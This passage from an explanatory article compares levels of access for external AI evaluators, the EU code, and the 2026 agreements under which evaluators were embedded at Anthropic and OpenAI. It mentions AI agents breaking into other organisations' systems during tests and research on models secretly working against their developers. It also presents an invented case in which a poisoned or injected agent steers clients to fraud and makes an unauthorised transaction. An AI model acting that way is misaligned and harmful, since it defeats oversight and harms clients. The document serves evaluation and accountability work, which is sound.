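| AL1 | Queries, visible reasoning, training snapshots, a version without refusal training, filters that can be switched off | System prompt, tools, topics in and out of the training data, design of the filters | Find out whether the model or a filter refused |
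| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Sampling settings, how the company ran its own tests | Measure rare outputs directly and look for hidden abilities |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Detailed training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | Look for the cause inside the product's own model |

AL1 and AL2 come with at least 20 business days, and AL3 with more. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models and AL2 for large jumps in capability. They suggest AL3 when a decision to release a model depends on the results, among other cases.

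Although AL1 is called black-box access, it includes much more than a customer gets. A red team with AL1 could run the component experiment on the product's real filter instead of building its own. With AL3, the team could alter activations in the target itself and would no longer need a stand-in for that.

One kind of access doesn't replace another. A tester who has the full training data may still find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger through queries alone. Evaluators can make little use of hundreds of pages of company documents if they have only a week for testing.

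Companies have reason to worry about security. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and gradients can help someone reconstruct its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that the model can stay on the company's servers while evaluators run approved analyses through an API. Accounts can expire automatically, a log can record every action, and the most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room. Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which auditors develop tests on mock versions of the model and data, and the company then runs the tests on the real ones. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors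 into nuclear facilities. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

These replies are stronger for limited access than for full access. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an API that is secure but flexible enough for thorough audits. Some requests that seem harmless, such as those for certain products of weights and activations, could let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model.

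The other objection is that staff have to set up the access and supervise evaluators, and a long test may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and a single contact person, as in other industries. They consider AL2 feasible for frontier companies today.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but they admit the code is open to interpretation.

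On their reading, companies have to give evaluators who monitor a released model access to its reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. They infer that evaluators who assess a model's full risks before release should get the same access. Evaluators also need enough information to judge whether the safeguards work. Where appropriate for the risk and the method, they should also get the system prompt, training data and earlier test results. None of this clearly requires a company to let outsiders read activations.

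### What evaluators received in 2026

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research nonprofit, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a pilot exercise.

METR also reviewed companies' arguments about risk. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample in a staff survey on the use of the model was too small. An outsider who had only queried Claude couldn't have assessed such an argument.

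AI companies promised outside evaluators more access after AI agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the steps are voluntary.

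The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to by mid-November. The details for Anthropic come from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The details for OpenAI, which signed its agreements on 16 November, come from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

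| Company and evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Accenture | Training, deployment and safety practices | Access comparable to an employee's; Anthropic pays |
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, but no user data, legal material or details of model architecture |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
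| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots of the model, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets priorities within that run |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training through model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings to be published |

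Goodfire's work comes closest to removing the need for an open-weight stand-in, because its interpretability researchers will analyse OpenAI's own models. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's main task, though, is to help OpenAI improve its training, so the public may learn little about the causes of particular failures.

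Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's. The projects are short, and the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired in October made similar criticisms. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed.

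Evaluators' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only information in categories agreed in advance. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

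Business ties and staffing also limit these arrangements. Accenture and Anthropic already have a joint business group, and evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His objection seems fair if METR's work is treated as a complete audit, but six people may be enough to investigate one incident.

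### One incident, three investigators

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented incident to show how access affects what investigators can conclude. Three parties investigate a financial firm's AI agent, which is built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have tampered with the training examples, planted a false document in the agent's database or hidden instructions in its input. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also have caused this.

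| Investigator | Evidence | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, fine-tuning data, training configuration | Poisoned fine-tuning examples caused the steering | High |
| Financial firm | Prompts, database, logs of the agent's actions and transaction checks | The database entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the recorded checks ran as configured | Medium |
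| Outside regulator | Transcripts, reported version names, tests on a stand-in | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or its input | Low |

The firm has what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call grey-box access. They use the term for access to a deployment's records, whereas testers often use it for access to token probabilities and fine-tuning.

The confidence levels illustrate the argument and weren't measured. The two researchers warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, so even the provider's conclusion isn't certain. The provider also has an interest in the answer. In this story it blames its own training data, but a real provider might prefer to blame the firm's database, and neither of the other parties could check.

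The exact text that the model received may be lost after each request unless the firm logs it, so the firm should save its logs and database before it starts looking for a cause. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which would make such logs more common. Training data lasts much longer and may explain the most, but it usually stays with the provider.

By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for version attestation, a verifiable, dated record that links a behaviour to the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents that produced it. Without one, the regulator can't show that the model it queries is the one that caused the harm.

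They also list the uncertainty of findings from stand-ins as an open problem. The regulator can put a confidence interval around the stand-in's failure rate, but the interval accounts only for chance variation in the stand-in's replies, not for the possibility that the provider's model fails for another reason. Investigators have no established way to estimate how likely that is.

Researchers could begin to measure how often an explanation based on one model is wrong about another by using pairs of open-weight models. They would treat one model as closed, explain its failures using the other, and then look inside the first to check the explanations. The error rate would be a rough guide for closed products, which may differ from any open-weight model in ways that outsiders can't check.
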